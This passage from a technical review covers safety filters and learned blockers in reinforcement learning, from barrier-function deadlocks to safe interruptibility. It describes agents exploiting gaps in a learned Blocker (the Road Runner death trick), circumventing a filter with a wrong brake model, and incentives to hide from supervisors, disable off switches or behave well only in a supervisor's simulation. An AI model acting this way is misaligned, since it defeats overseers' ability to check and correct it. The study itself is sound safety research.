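where the designer chooses the positive number α. Far from the edge h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. A command that satisfies the rule passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the closest command that does satisfy it, which for many robots is a small calculation that a computer can repeat at every control step.

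### A robot that stops in front of an obstacle

Suppose a robot has to reach the point (4, 0), measured in metres, and a round obstacle of radius 1 sits at the origin. The robot can change its velocity instantly. The task policy proposes the velocity (4 − x, −y), which points at the goal. Let h = x² + y² − 1 and α = 1. At (−2, 0), h is 3, and moving right at speed v makes h fall at a rate of 4v. The rule allows h to fall at a rate of at most αh, which is 3 here, so the filter cuts the proposed speed from 6 to 0.75 metres per second.

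| Position | h | Proposed speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 8 | 7 | 1.33 |
| (−2, 0) | 3 | 6 | 0.75 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 1.25 | 5.5 | 0.42 |
| (−1.1, 0) | 0.21 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The robot slows as it approaches (−1, 0) and stops there because the filtered command is zero. Moving sideways would also be safe, but the filter applies the smallest change that makes the command safe, which is to remove its forward speed. Roboticists call this a deadlock. Raising α to 10 lets the robot approach faster, but it stops in the same place.

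### When a nudge frees the robot

A real robot is seldom exactly on the line between the obstacle's centre and the goal. Suppose it touches the obstacle slightly to one side, at an angle θ from the halting point (−1, 0), measured at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along the surface, so the robot slides away from the halting point at 4 sin θ metres per second. At 6 degrees this is about 0.4 metres per second, and the robot then speeds up. At about (0.25, 0.97) it has a clear line to the goal and leaves the obstacle.

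A small change to the task policy makes the halt much worse. Imagine that the robot also tries to stay in the middle of a corridor, so it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly and proposes (4 − x, −6y). Its speed along the surface, away from the halting point, is now

sin θ × (4 − 5 cos θ)

This is negative at any angle below 37 degrees, so a robot nudged away from (−1, 0) slides back and stays there. The robot can also stop at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6), where the command again points straight at the obstacle's centre, but a nudge frees it from those two points.

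*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives a general condition for a halt that nudges can't undo. The paper describes the task by a function V that is lowest at the goal and that the robot tries to reduce. At a halt on the obstacle's surface, V and h change most steeply along the same line. The halt is stable if V curves more sharply there than h does, once h has been scaled so that the two slopes match. In the corridor example, the sideways curvature of V is the strength of the sideways correction and the scaled curvature of h is 5, so the halt is stable at a strength of 6 and unstable at 1. The paper studies a controller that handles the goal and the safety rule in one calculation, but the plain filter has the same threshold in the corridor example. In the paper's simulations, which also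 used a ratio of 6 to 1, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle failed to reach the goal.

### Deadlocks, loops and corners

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plain filter can add points where the robot halts only at the edge of the safe region. Their positions don't depend on α or on which valid function h the designer picks for that region, so making the filter less cautious won't remove them.

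For a robot moving in a plane around a single obstacle of limited size, they also find that if every halt is either stable or unstable, meaning a nudge can undo it, there is exactly one more unstable halt than there are stable ones. The first robot above has one unstable halt, and the second has two unstable halts and one stable one. So a filter around such an obstacle always creates at least one place where the robot can stop short of its goal.

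Retuning the task policy can make a halt unstable, as the corridor example suggests, but not always. Mestres and colleagues construct an unsafe region with an inward bend that leaves a stable halt under every task controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In another of their examples, the robot can get stuck anywhere along a line segment.

A filtered robot can also keep moving without ever reaching the goal. In a plane, a large enough α rules out endless loops, so every path that stays within a limited area ends at the goal or at a halt. This isn't true in three dimensions. Mestres and colleagues describe a system whose task controller spirals in towards the goal, with a ball in the way. On the far side of the ball, the filter can keep the system circling forever, whatever the value of α. The danger in this example is limited because the circle is unstable, so a slight push sends the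 system either to a halt at the point farthest from the goal or on around the ball.

If the unsafe region is endless, like an infinitely long wall, a robot with fewer independent controls than quantities to control may stay safe but move ever further away. Mestres and colleagues show that for any such robot with linear equations of motion, there is a safe region where no controller can prevent this if the robot starts from certain points.

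Several obstacles together can halt a robot even when none of them would alone. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, work out when this happens. For example, a robot driving into a V-shaped corner could slide along either wall if it were the only one, but in the corner the corrections from the two walls together cancel the command exactly. If nudged along one wall, the robot slides back in. With several rules at once, there may also be no command that satisfies all of them.

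Some remedies change the task side. The 2020 paper by Reis and colleagues proposes rotating V around the goal as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the command never points straight into it. All the robots in their simulations then reached the goal. This wouldn't help the first robot in the example, because its V is the same in every direction, so rotating it changes nothing. The 2025 paper lists other remedies, including a neural network that predicts how long a robot will be stuck and adjusts the filter accordingly.

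### The separation theorem

A task policy that learns can also escape, because it receives little reward while it is stuck. At (−1, 0), the filter doesn't change a proposal to move straight up, and a policy trained with the filter in place can discover that this move leads to the goal.

Oh and colleagues proved that such a policy need not lose any return if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter φ converts every action a that the task policy proposes in state s into a safe action φ(s, a), and leaves a unchanged if it is already safe. An action counts as safe only if it is certain to keep the agent inside the largest possible safe set. The theorem also requires bounded rewards and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind.

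The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Every episode starts in the safe set and every executed action keeps the robot there, so even an untrained task policy cannot cause a failure. The filtered environment has fixed rules, so a learning algorithm that converges in other environments with fixed rules also converges in this one.

It remains to show that the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any safe policy. The best return V from a state s satisfies

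V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

where r is the immediate reward for the executed action. As a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe actions, since the filter never outputs an unsafe one and never alters a safe one. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent had chosen directly from the safe actions. Both problems lead to the same equation, and that equation has only one solution because γ is below 1. If training comes within some margin of the best filtered return, the executed behaviour comes within the same margin of the best safe policy.

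The filter in the obstacle example is stricter than necessary. At (−2, 0) it slowed a robot that could safely have gone faster and stopped later. The same argument covers such a filter as long as it is fixed, leaves permitted actions unchanged, and converts the rest into permitted ones. The trained policy then matches the best policy that the filter allows, which may be worse than the best safe one.

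### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. Exact methods for computing the safe set can handle only about six continuous quantities, and these cars observed at least 40, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and a value function that estimates whether the car can still avoid failure.

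They built two filters from these parts. The first relied only on the learned value. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car stopped safely. A stopped car stays safe, so this check doesn't depend on the learned value being accurate.

Across five random seeds, the filter that simulated ahead had no violations in either task. The filter that used the learned value had some, but fewer than two methods without a filter, one that ended each episode at the first violation and one that tried to keep the expected number of violations within a budget. Policies trained with either filter had returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the filter that simulated ahead led to faster learning and clearly higher returns than any other method.

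The theorem doesn't predict that last advantage. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving faster around the circle brings the car close to the wall, and that the filter let it spend its training on productive driving instead of crashes. The zero-violation result is convincing for these tasks, but it depends on an accurate simulation, which was easy to get because the car was simulated too. They also tried several cut-offs for the learned value and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so the reported results may somewhat overstate how well that filter works.

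### A filter with the wrong model

Training through a filter can make matters worse if the filter has a gap. *FAITH* includes a test in which a simple vehicle on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre and can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, which creates an incentive to leave the permitted zone.

One filter in the test assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly, even though its braking is limited. The filter allows an outward speed of up to α times the distance to the edge. At 0.5 units from the edge, α = 0.5 allows a speed of 0.25, from which the vehicle can stop within 0.03 units. With α = 3, the filter allows a speed of 1.5, from which the vehicle needs 1.125 units to stop, more than the 0.5 available.

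The researchers trained a task policy through each version of the filter and tested it from starting points where safety was possible. With α = 0.5, 99.95% of the runs were safe and the average return was −241. With α = 3, none were safe and the return was −187, better than the −219 of the best safe controller. The task policy earned the extra reward by leaving the permitted zone while the filter was running. It could circumvent the filter because the filter's model of the brakes was wrong.

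### Chattering

A task policy trained without its safety filter can keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, causing the robot to chatter. Suppose a robot moves 10 centimetres per step and must stay at least 50 centimetres from a wall. Whenever the filter blocks a step forward, a fallback policy moves the robot back 10 centimetres. At 50 centimetres, the task policy proposes a step forward, the filter blocks it, and the robot backs up to 60. The next step forward is safe, so the robot returns to 50. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with the filter overriding the task policy at every second step.

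A filter that makes the smallest possible change would bring this robot to a smooth stop instead, but the robot would still be stuck. Training the task policy through the filter is a more promising fix. When *FAITH* removed this part of the training in the circling task, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. The researchers attribute the lower return to a task policy that hadn't adapted to the filter. They suspect that the policy's extra unsafe proposals also made it harder to learn a good filter, since *FAITH* trains both at the same time.

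### Action aliasing

Training through the filter creates another difficulty because different proposals can become the same executed action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. At (−1, 0), forward speeds of 5, 1 and 0.1 all become 0, so the proposals (5, 1) and (1, 1) both become (0, 1).

Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating how its return would change if it altered its command slightly. When a robot is pushing against the obstacle, commanding a slightly lower forward speed does not change what happens, so the estimate does not favour slowing down. If the policy proposed going forward at 5 metres per second and the best action were to back away at 0.5, the estimate would not move the policy toward that action. The policy can still learn about sideways motion, because the filter does not change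 that part of the command.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The second treats it as the last step of the policy and calculates exactly how each change in the proposed command alters the executed one. For changes that point straight into the obstacle, this calculated effect is zero, so the learner has no slope to follow. The first method has to estimate the effect from experience, and errors in the estimate can leave a nonzero slope that happens to help.

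The tests mostly support this. For policies that always give the same command in the same situation, treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on three of four tasks: balancing a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The other method did slightly better on the fourth, a pendulum, but several of its runs on the harder tasks never converged to a good policy. For one common type of algorithm, which adds random variation to the commands, the two methods are mathematically identical.

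The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter has to intervene:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed command)²

With the penalty, a forward speed of 1 scores better than a speed of 5, so training favours speeds closer to the safe range. For the randomly varying policies, the penalty improved results greatly on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly on the building, but made navigation slightly worse.

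In principle, the best policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe command itself. But the best routes in the navigation task run close to obstacles, so a policy with random variation in its commands will sometimes propose an unsafe one and be penalized, which may explain the loss. Markgraf and colleagues also developed a penalty for the method that builds the filter into the policy. For policies without random variation, that method matched or beat the alternative when it used the better of two corrections on each task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

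### Giving blocked actions no value

*RECREG* deals with a related problem for agents that choose from a list of separate actions. Its shield is still learning in the early stages and may let through an unsafe action that earns a lot. The task policy then assigns that action a high value and can get stuck proposing it. Recovery RL, an earlier method, credits a blocked proposal with whatever the replacement action goes on to earn. *RECREG* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Its own update distinguishes between the two cases:

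Q(s, a) = expected [ r + γ × highest Q in the next state ], if the shield allows a

Q(s, a) = 0, if the shield blocks a

A blocked action gets a value of 0 instead of the value of its replacement, so the policy learns to propose something else. The proof that this leads to the best permitted policy assumes that no reward is negative. If every step had a reward of -1, the value of 0 would make blocked actions look better than permitted ones.

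In a set of small grid worlds and control problems, *RECREG* met its safety target in almost every case, while Recovery RL and the other methods were less reliable. The researchers also compared it on four tasks with a shield that divides a risk budget among the possible outcomes of each action. With full knowledge of the environment's probabilities, *RECREG* earned more reward on all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a game with coloured bombs. These results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the zero-value rule contributes, because *RECREG* also differs from Recovery RL in how it decides which actions are safe.

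### When no safe action is left

A filter that looks for the closest safe command has no answer when every command is unsafe. A strong push can put a walking robot in that position. *FAITH* handles this case with a filter that is itself a neural network. A second network estimates the worst harm that will follow each action if the robot behaves as safely as it can from then on. The filter learns to choose the command that minimises

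(size of the change)² + λ × (predicted harm above the permitted level)

When λ is large, the filter chooses a safe command close to the proposed one, if any safe command exists. Otherwise, it chooses roughly the least harmful command, so the robot needs no separate fallback policy.

The filter works only if the weight λ is large enough. For the vehicle on a line, 99.99% of runs stayed safe at half the chosen value of λ, but only 0.01% did at a quarter of it. The task rewarded the vehicle for being outside the permitted zone, and at the lower weight the filter no longer kept it inside.

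The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of an area representing a person. In one task it walked at a given speed, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The table compares *FAITH* with an unfiltered policy and with a simpler filter that applies a control barrier function to the walking command as if the whole robot were a single moving point.

| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
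|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simple filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

When walking, the robot with the *FAITH* filter was as safe as the one with the most cautious simple filter and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. After a push, it was safer than the robot with that simple filter by less than one percentage point in 4,096 runs, which could be chance. Its return was much lower because, when the push was too strong, it gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, and it no longer earned points for walking once it was on the ground.

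That is a sensible choice if the area contains a person, but it depends on how the researchers defined harm. They measured only how far any part of the robot reached into the area, not how hard it would hit somebody, and a fall outside the area didn't count. They showed both behaviours on a real robot, which recovered from a light push and fell away after a strong one, but they collected no safety statistics from it.

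### Robots that train with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between training with a filter and adding one later. In its experiments, two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In a second version, one robot attacked and the other defended.

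The researchers trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the task policies with this filter in place. For comparison, they trained policies with four other safety methods and tested each one without the filter and with it added after training. Every policy played 31,200 games in each version. The table shows two of the four methods, one that ended training episodes at a violation and one that adjusted a penalty for violations during training.

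| Policy | Race: won | Race: safe | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episodes ended at violations | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adjusted penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

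In the race, adding the filter later made all four of the other methods safer, by up to 22 percentage points, and changed their win rates by at most about 7 points. In the attacking and defending game, however, the filter lowered the win rate of the policy trained with early endings by 22 percentage points without making it safer.

Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe moves in some situations, so the filter often interrupted them. The policies trained with the filter learned tactics that avoided needless overrides. They also discovered feints and sudden turns earlier in training. The researchers attribute this to the filter braking or steadying the robot before it could fall. A policy that learns this way relies on the filter to catch its riskier moves, so removing the filter after training would probably be dangerous. Even with the filter, one race in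 ten included a violation, because the filter was a learned approximation.

Wu and colleagues extend the separation theorem to games of this kind. With perfect filters on both sides, training can produce policies that no safe opponent can exploit. The guarantee doesn't cover reckless opponents, but some policies in the tournament had no filter, and they also did poorly. Against the policy trained with the filter, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods.

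The researchers also had real robots play against a person, with ten attacks and ten defences for each method. The policy trained with the filter scored in seven attacks and held the person off in seven defences, with three safety violations in total. The next best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, with six violations. These numbers are small, and none of the other robots had a filter, so the trials don't show what adding one after training would have done. A policy trained to keep its expected violations within a set limit committed none in its ten defences, but it walked passively across the field and never stopped the person from scoring.

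## A learned blocker in Atari games

A filter needs a formula for what is dangerous and a shield needs a rule, but people can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write down either. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to copy a person's judgement and used it to protect agents while they learned to play Atari games.

The researchers chose one outcome in each of three games to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on level 1. A player can avoid all three at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but didn't need any skill at the game.

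### How the Blocker learned

A researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The computer recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the researcher had blocked it. The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to predict the researcher's decisions. They set its threshold to catch every catastrophic action if possible, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones. The Blocker then supervised the agent without the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

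In Pong, the Blocker replaced a forbidden action with a move upwards. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it made the agent choose again. It always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, even if that score was above the threshold, so that the agent had at least one action available.

In Space Invaders, the agent responded to the first overrides by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, where nobody blocked it. It therefore produced no examples of shots at the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for these examples would take about 70 hours of labelling, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

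### Success in Pong and Space Invaders

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked with agents that had not supplied its training data. One of them had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time.

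This is good evidence that the Blocker can withstand many attempts, but Pong is an easy case. Only the paddle's height matters, so the forbidden actions look similar, and 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for training. The ordinary game also gives no points for entering the zone, so an agent that found a gap in the Blocker by chance would have no incentive to use it again.

### The Road Runner exploit

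In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues presume that the Blocker failed because this position looks different from the others.

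The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. At the lowest rate, the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames. A version of the Blocker before both of these had failed on different examples, so training had exposed more than one gap.

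### How training finds the errors

The agent didn't need any information about the Blocker. It only had to try many situations and repeat whatever earned points. A situation that comes up once in a million frames will come up about 16 times in 16 million. The Blocker also penalizes the agent, but only for fatal moves that it recognizes. If it misses one, the agent gets the extra points and no penalty.

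Suppose there are 1,000 ways to die and the Blocker recognises 999 of them. At first the agent tries them all equally often, so the Blocker would catch 99.9% of attempts in a test. Now suppose that each round of learning makes the unrecognised way four times as likely relative to the others. After five rounds it accounts for about half of the agent's attempts. After ten rounds it accounts for 99.9%, so the Blocker misses almost every attempt even though it hasn't changed.

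A low average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a learned safety module will perform with a task policy that is still learning. The average depends on which situations the test contains, and the task policy changes which situations come up. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem in their separation theorem by assuming that the filter has no gaps for the task policy to find.

### Why the Blocker had to stay on

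Saunders and colleagues tested whether the Blocker could be removed once an agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. A person blocked the agents at first, and afterwards they only received penalties for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely.

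The table shows how many catastrophes per game, on average, an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted while the Blocker was on.

| How the agent picks actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent seems to keep attempting catastrophic actions because it forgets to avoid the forbidden zone. While it stays out of the zone, it receives no penalties for entering, and it can lose what it learned about the zone as its network adjusts to the rest of the game. The attempts continued when the researchers removed the randomness from the agent's choices, and fell only when learning stopped. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

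Without the Blocker, the agent in the first row would cause a catastrophe in roughly one game in 80. Switching off learning helps, but it could freeze a policy that has just forgotten the danger.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that, even in toy problems, agents periodically return to catastrophes they have forgotten. It adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is imminent and lowers the agent's Q-values accordingly. This reduces the agent's incentive to approach danger but doesn't block any actions.

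Besides forgetting, another reason to keep a safety module on is that the task policy may still be unsafe without it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a filter's guarantee applies to the filtered action, so the policy underneath doesn't inherit it. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) switched off the safety module after training in a robot navigation test. The task policy's average violation cost was 8.0, compared with 15.8 for a policy trained with no safety module. Rewarding the policy during training for agreeing with the module's corrections lowered the cost to 4.3.

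### The cost of human labels

The time a person needs to label enough examples is

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. There were only 166 observations for each attempted catastrophe because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, there were about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have raised the labelling time to about 110 days. A Blocker for a careful agent thus takes much longer to build, although the agent may still need one.

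Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, would take at least a year. They suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them.

### Recovery RL and its safety critic

The Atari Blocker dealt only with catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. A safety critic is a network that looks further ahead, estimating the chance that an action will eventually lead to a violation. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combined one with a learned fallback policy. The critic's estimate follows this rule:

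risk = 1, if the current state is a violation

risk = γ × expected risk at the next step, otherwise

When the risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the fallback policy takes over. In one navigation task, the researchers used γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which triggers the fallback. At six steps the risk is about 0.26, so the task policy stays in control.

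The critic first learns from recorded examples of violations. For a simulated robot that had to pull out a block without toppling others, it learned from 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of them with violations. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a real surgical robot steering around obstacles, it achieved about three times as many.

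Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when each violation happened. In the block-pulling task, the fallback policy was already active in at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger, but the fallback failed to prevent the violation, sometimes perhaps because it was activated too late. On the real robot, which relied on camera images, the fallback was never active when a violation happened. The critic had missed the danger, so a better fallback policy would not have helped.

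### Critics since 2025

Critics can miss danger because they learn from behaviour unlike the behaviour they later have to judge. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained on the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never pick up the object that the task requires the robot to move. In use, these critics have to judge a task policy that drags the object across the table. *FAITH* keeps old examples of unsafe situations so that its critic doesn't forget them, and it sometimes lets its fallback policy act during training to give the critic more varied data. Replacing the fallback policy's data with more data from the task policy reduced the share of safe runs for the vehicle on a line from 100% to about 84%.

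Selection also affects numerical risk estimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true risk of 0.10, the limit is 0.06, and a critic's estimates are off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The critic allows only actions whose risk it underestimates by at least 0.04, so every action it allows exceeds the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports fewer violations than earlier methods after correcting for such underestimates. Adding a safety margin to every estimate is less reliable. In one of the paper's comparisons, a margin of 5 led to more violations than a margin of 3.

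A critic can also block actions when it has too little data to estimate their risk. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a critic that estimates both the risk and how well its training data support that estimate. Either a high risk or weak support triggers the fallback policy. This is a sensible response to the Road Runner exploit, in which the fatal position looked unfamiliar. A real robot learning to insert a USB connector had 15 unsafe events per three-hour training run with this critic, 32 when the same critic used only the risk estimate, and 56 with no safety module. After training, the robot succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 71% with no safety module.

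The critic still missed many failures, especially when the researchers changed the scene, for example by adding objects or rearranging cables. The table shows the share of unsafe runs the critic detected.

| Task | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block of a stack | 92% | 73% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 66% | 48% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 82% | 57% |

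Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, used a learned model to predict failures a few steps ahead. On real robots, their method cut the failures that needed human help by 73.1%. They froze both the model and the fallback policy while the task policy learned, which prevents forgetting but also means neither can learn from a new kind of failure.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's threshold as errors appear, and proves a long-run limit on the average error rate. With a limit of 1%, a million steps could include about 10,000 errors, possibly all in the same corner of the screen. However, the filter becomes stricter when it detects errors, which the Atari Blocker could not do without retraining.

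### Agents that learn when to step in

Other recent systems are meant to do the overseer's whole job. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a module that steps in when a robot arm stops making progress. Across five tasks, the share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. The module mainly detects wasted effort, so these figures are weak evidence that it can prevent harm.

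Its successor learns alongside the task policy and chooses whether to leave the policy in control, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program written for the task. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, report that people controlled only 0.77% of training steps and that the robots succeeded in 89.67% of tests. But automated help or a person controlled 56% of the training steps, so the task policy was far from independent during training. People could still override the system for safety, which was mostly needed early on, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe situations. Lin and colleagues suspect that the earlier module needed more human help because its fixed recovery behaviour didn't cover all the failures of a changing task policy.

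Human corrections are not always worth copying either. In a study of eight people supervising simulated robots, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. An Atari overseer was probably right more often, because recognising an imminent catastrophe is easier than choosing the best movement. But the Road Runner labels still contained mistakes, and deaths fell sharply after the researchers corrected them and retrained the Blocker.

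## How different learning methods respond to being overridden

The Road Runner agent found a fatal move that the Blocker missed, and the agent repeated it because the extra points counted in its learning. Other learning methods respond differently to overrides, and some settle on the policy they would have learned if nobody had overridden them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows why it can be useful for a learning method to ignore overrides. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average payoff for carrying a box to 0.5. A robot that learns from this average will stay inside, even though nobody intended the shutdowns to change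 its job.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it does what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such a robot keeps going outside and has no incentive to avoid the person who shuts it down or to provoke a shutdown.

### Modified actions and two incentives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this idea to every kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent executes the action its policy chooses. A modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule for what the agent executes instead:

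P_A(a | π, s) = probability of executing action a in state s under policy π

A shield gives every blocked action zero probability of being executed. The rule that determines which action is executed can also depend on the agent's whole policy, as when a supervisor checks how the agent would behave in another situation before letting it act in the current one. Such a rule can also describe accidents, like a damaged motor that no longer follows commands.

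An agent can get more reward under such a rule by reaching situations where overrides are weaker, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling its off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid triggering the override in the situation the agent is already in. A policy might pick an action that the supervisor allows, or its neural network might look harmless to somebody inspecting it. A learning method has one of these incentives if changing the override rule would change the policy it learns in the corresponding way, so neither incentive implies intention.

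### What each method learns from an override

Suppose an agent executes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Three of the methods move Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′)

Virtual Sarsa: r + γ × (Q-value in s′ of an action drawn from the policy)

Empirical Sarsa: r + γ × (Q-value in s′ of the action the agent executes there)

In all three, a is the executed action. If the delivery robot proposes cutting across and a supervisor makes it wait, the result changes the Q-value of waiting but not that of cutting across, so the robot has no reason to stop proposing to cut across.

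The methods differ in how they value the next state. For example, the best action in that state might be worth 10, but a supervisor always replaces it with waiting, which is worth 0. With γ = 0.8 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values the move into that state at 8. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same value once its policy favours the best action. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of waiting, the action actually taken, so it values the move at 0 and learns to avoid the state. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current choice, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

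Ordinary Sarsa works like the empirical version. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa with the change that defines the virtual version. Researchers had previously suggested that a method's response to overrides depends on whether it learns the value of the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or of another policy, as Q-learning can. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides.

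A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward, as in evolution strategies. Each policy's total reward includes the effect of every override, so this approach creates both incentives.

### A supervisor that checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt compared the methods in a test with three states. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor stops the agent, and the agent loses 3 points.

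Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the test, leaving out random exploration.

| Method | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but stopped | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but stopped | −2.6 |
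| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

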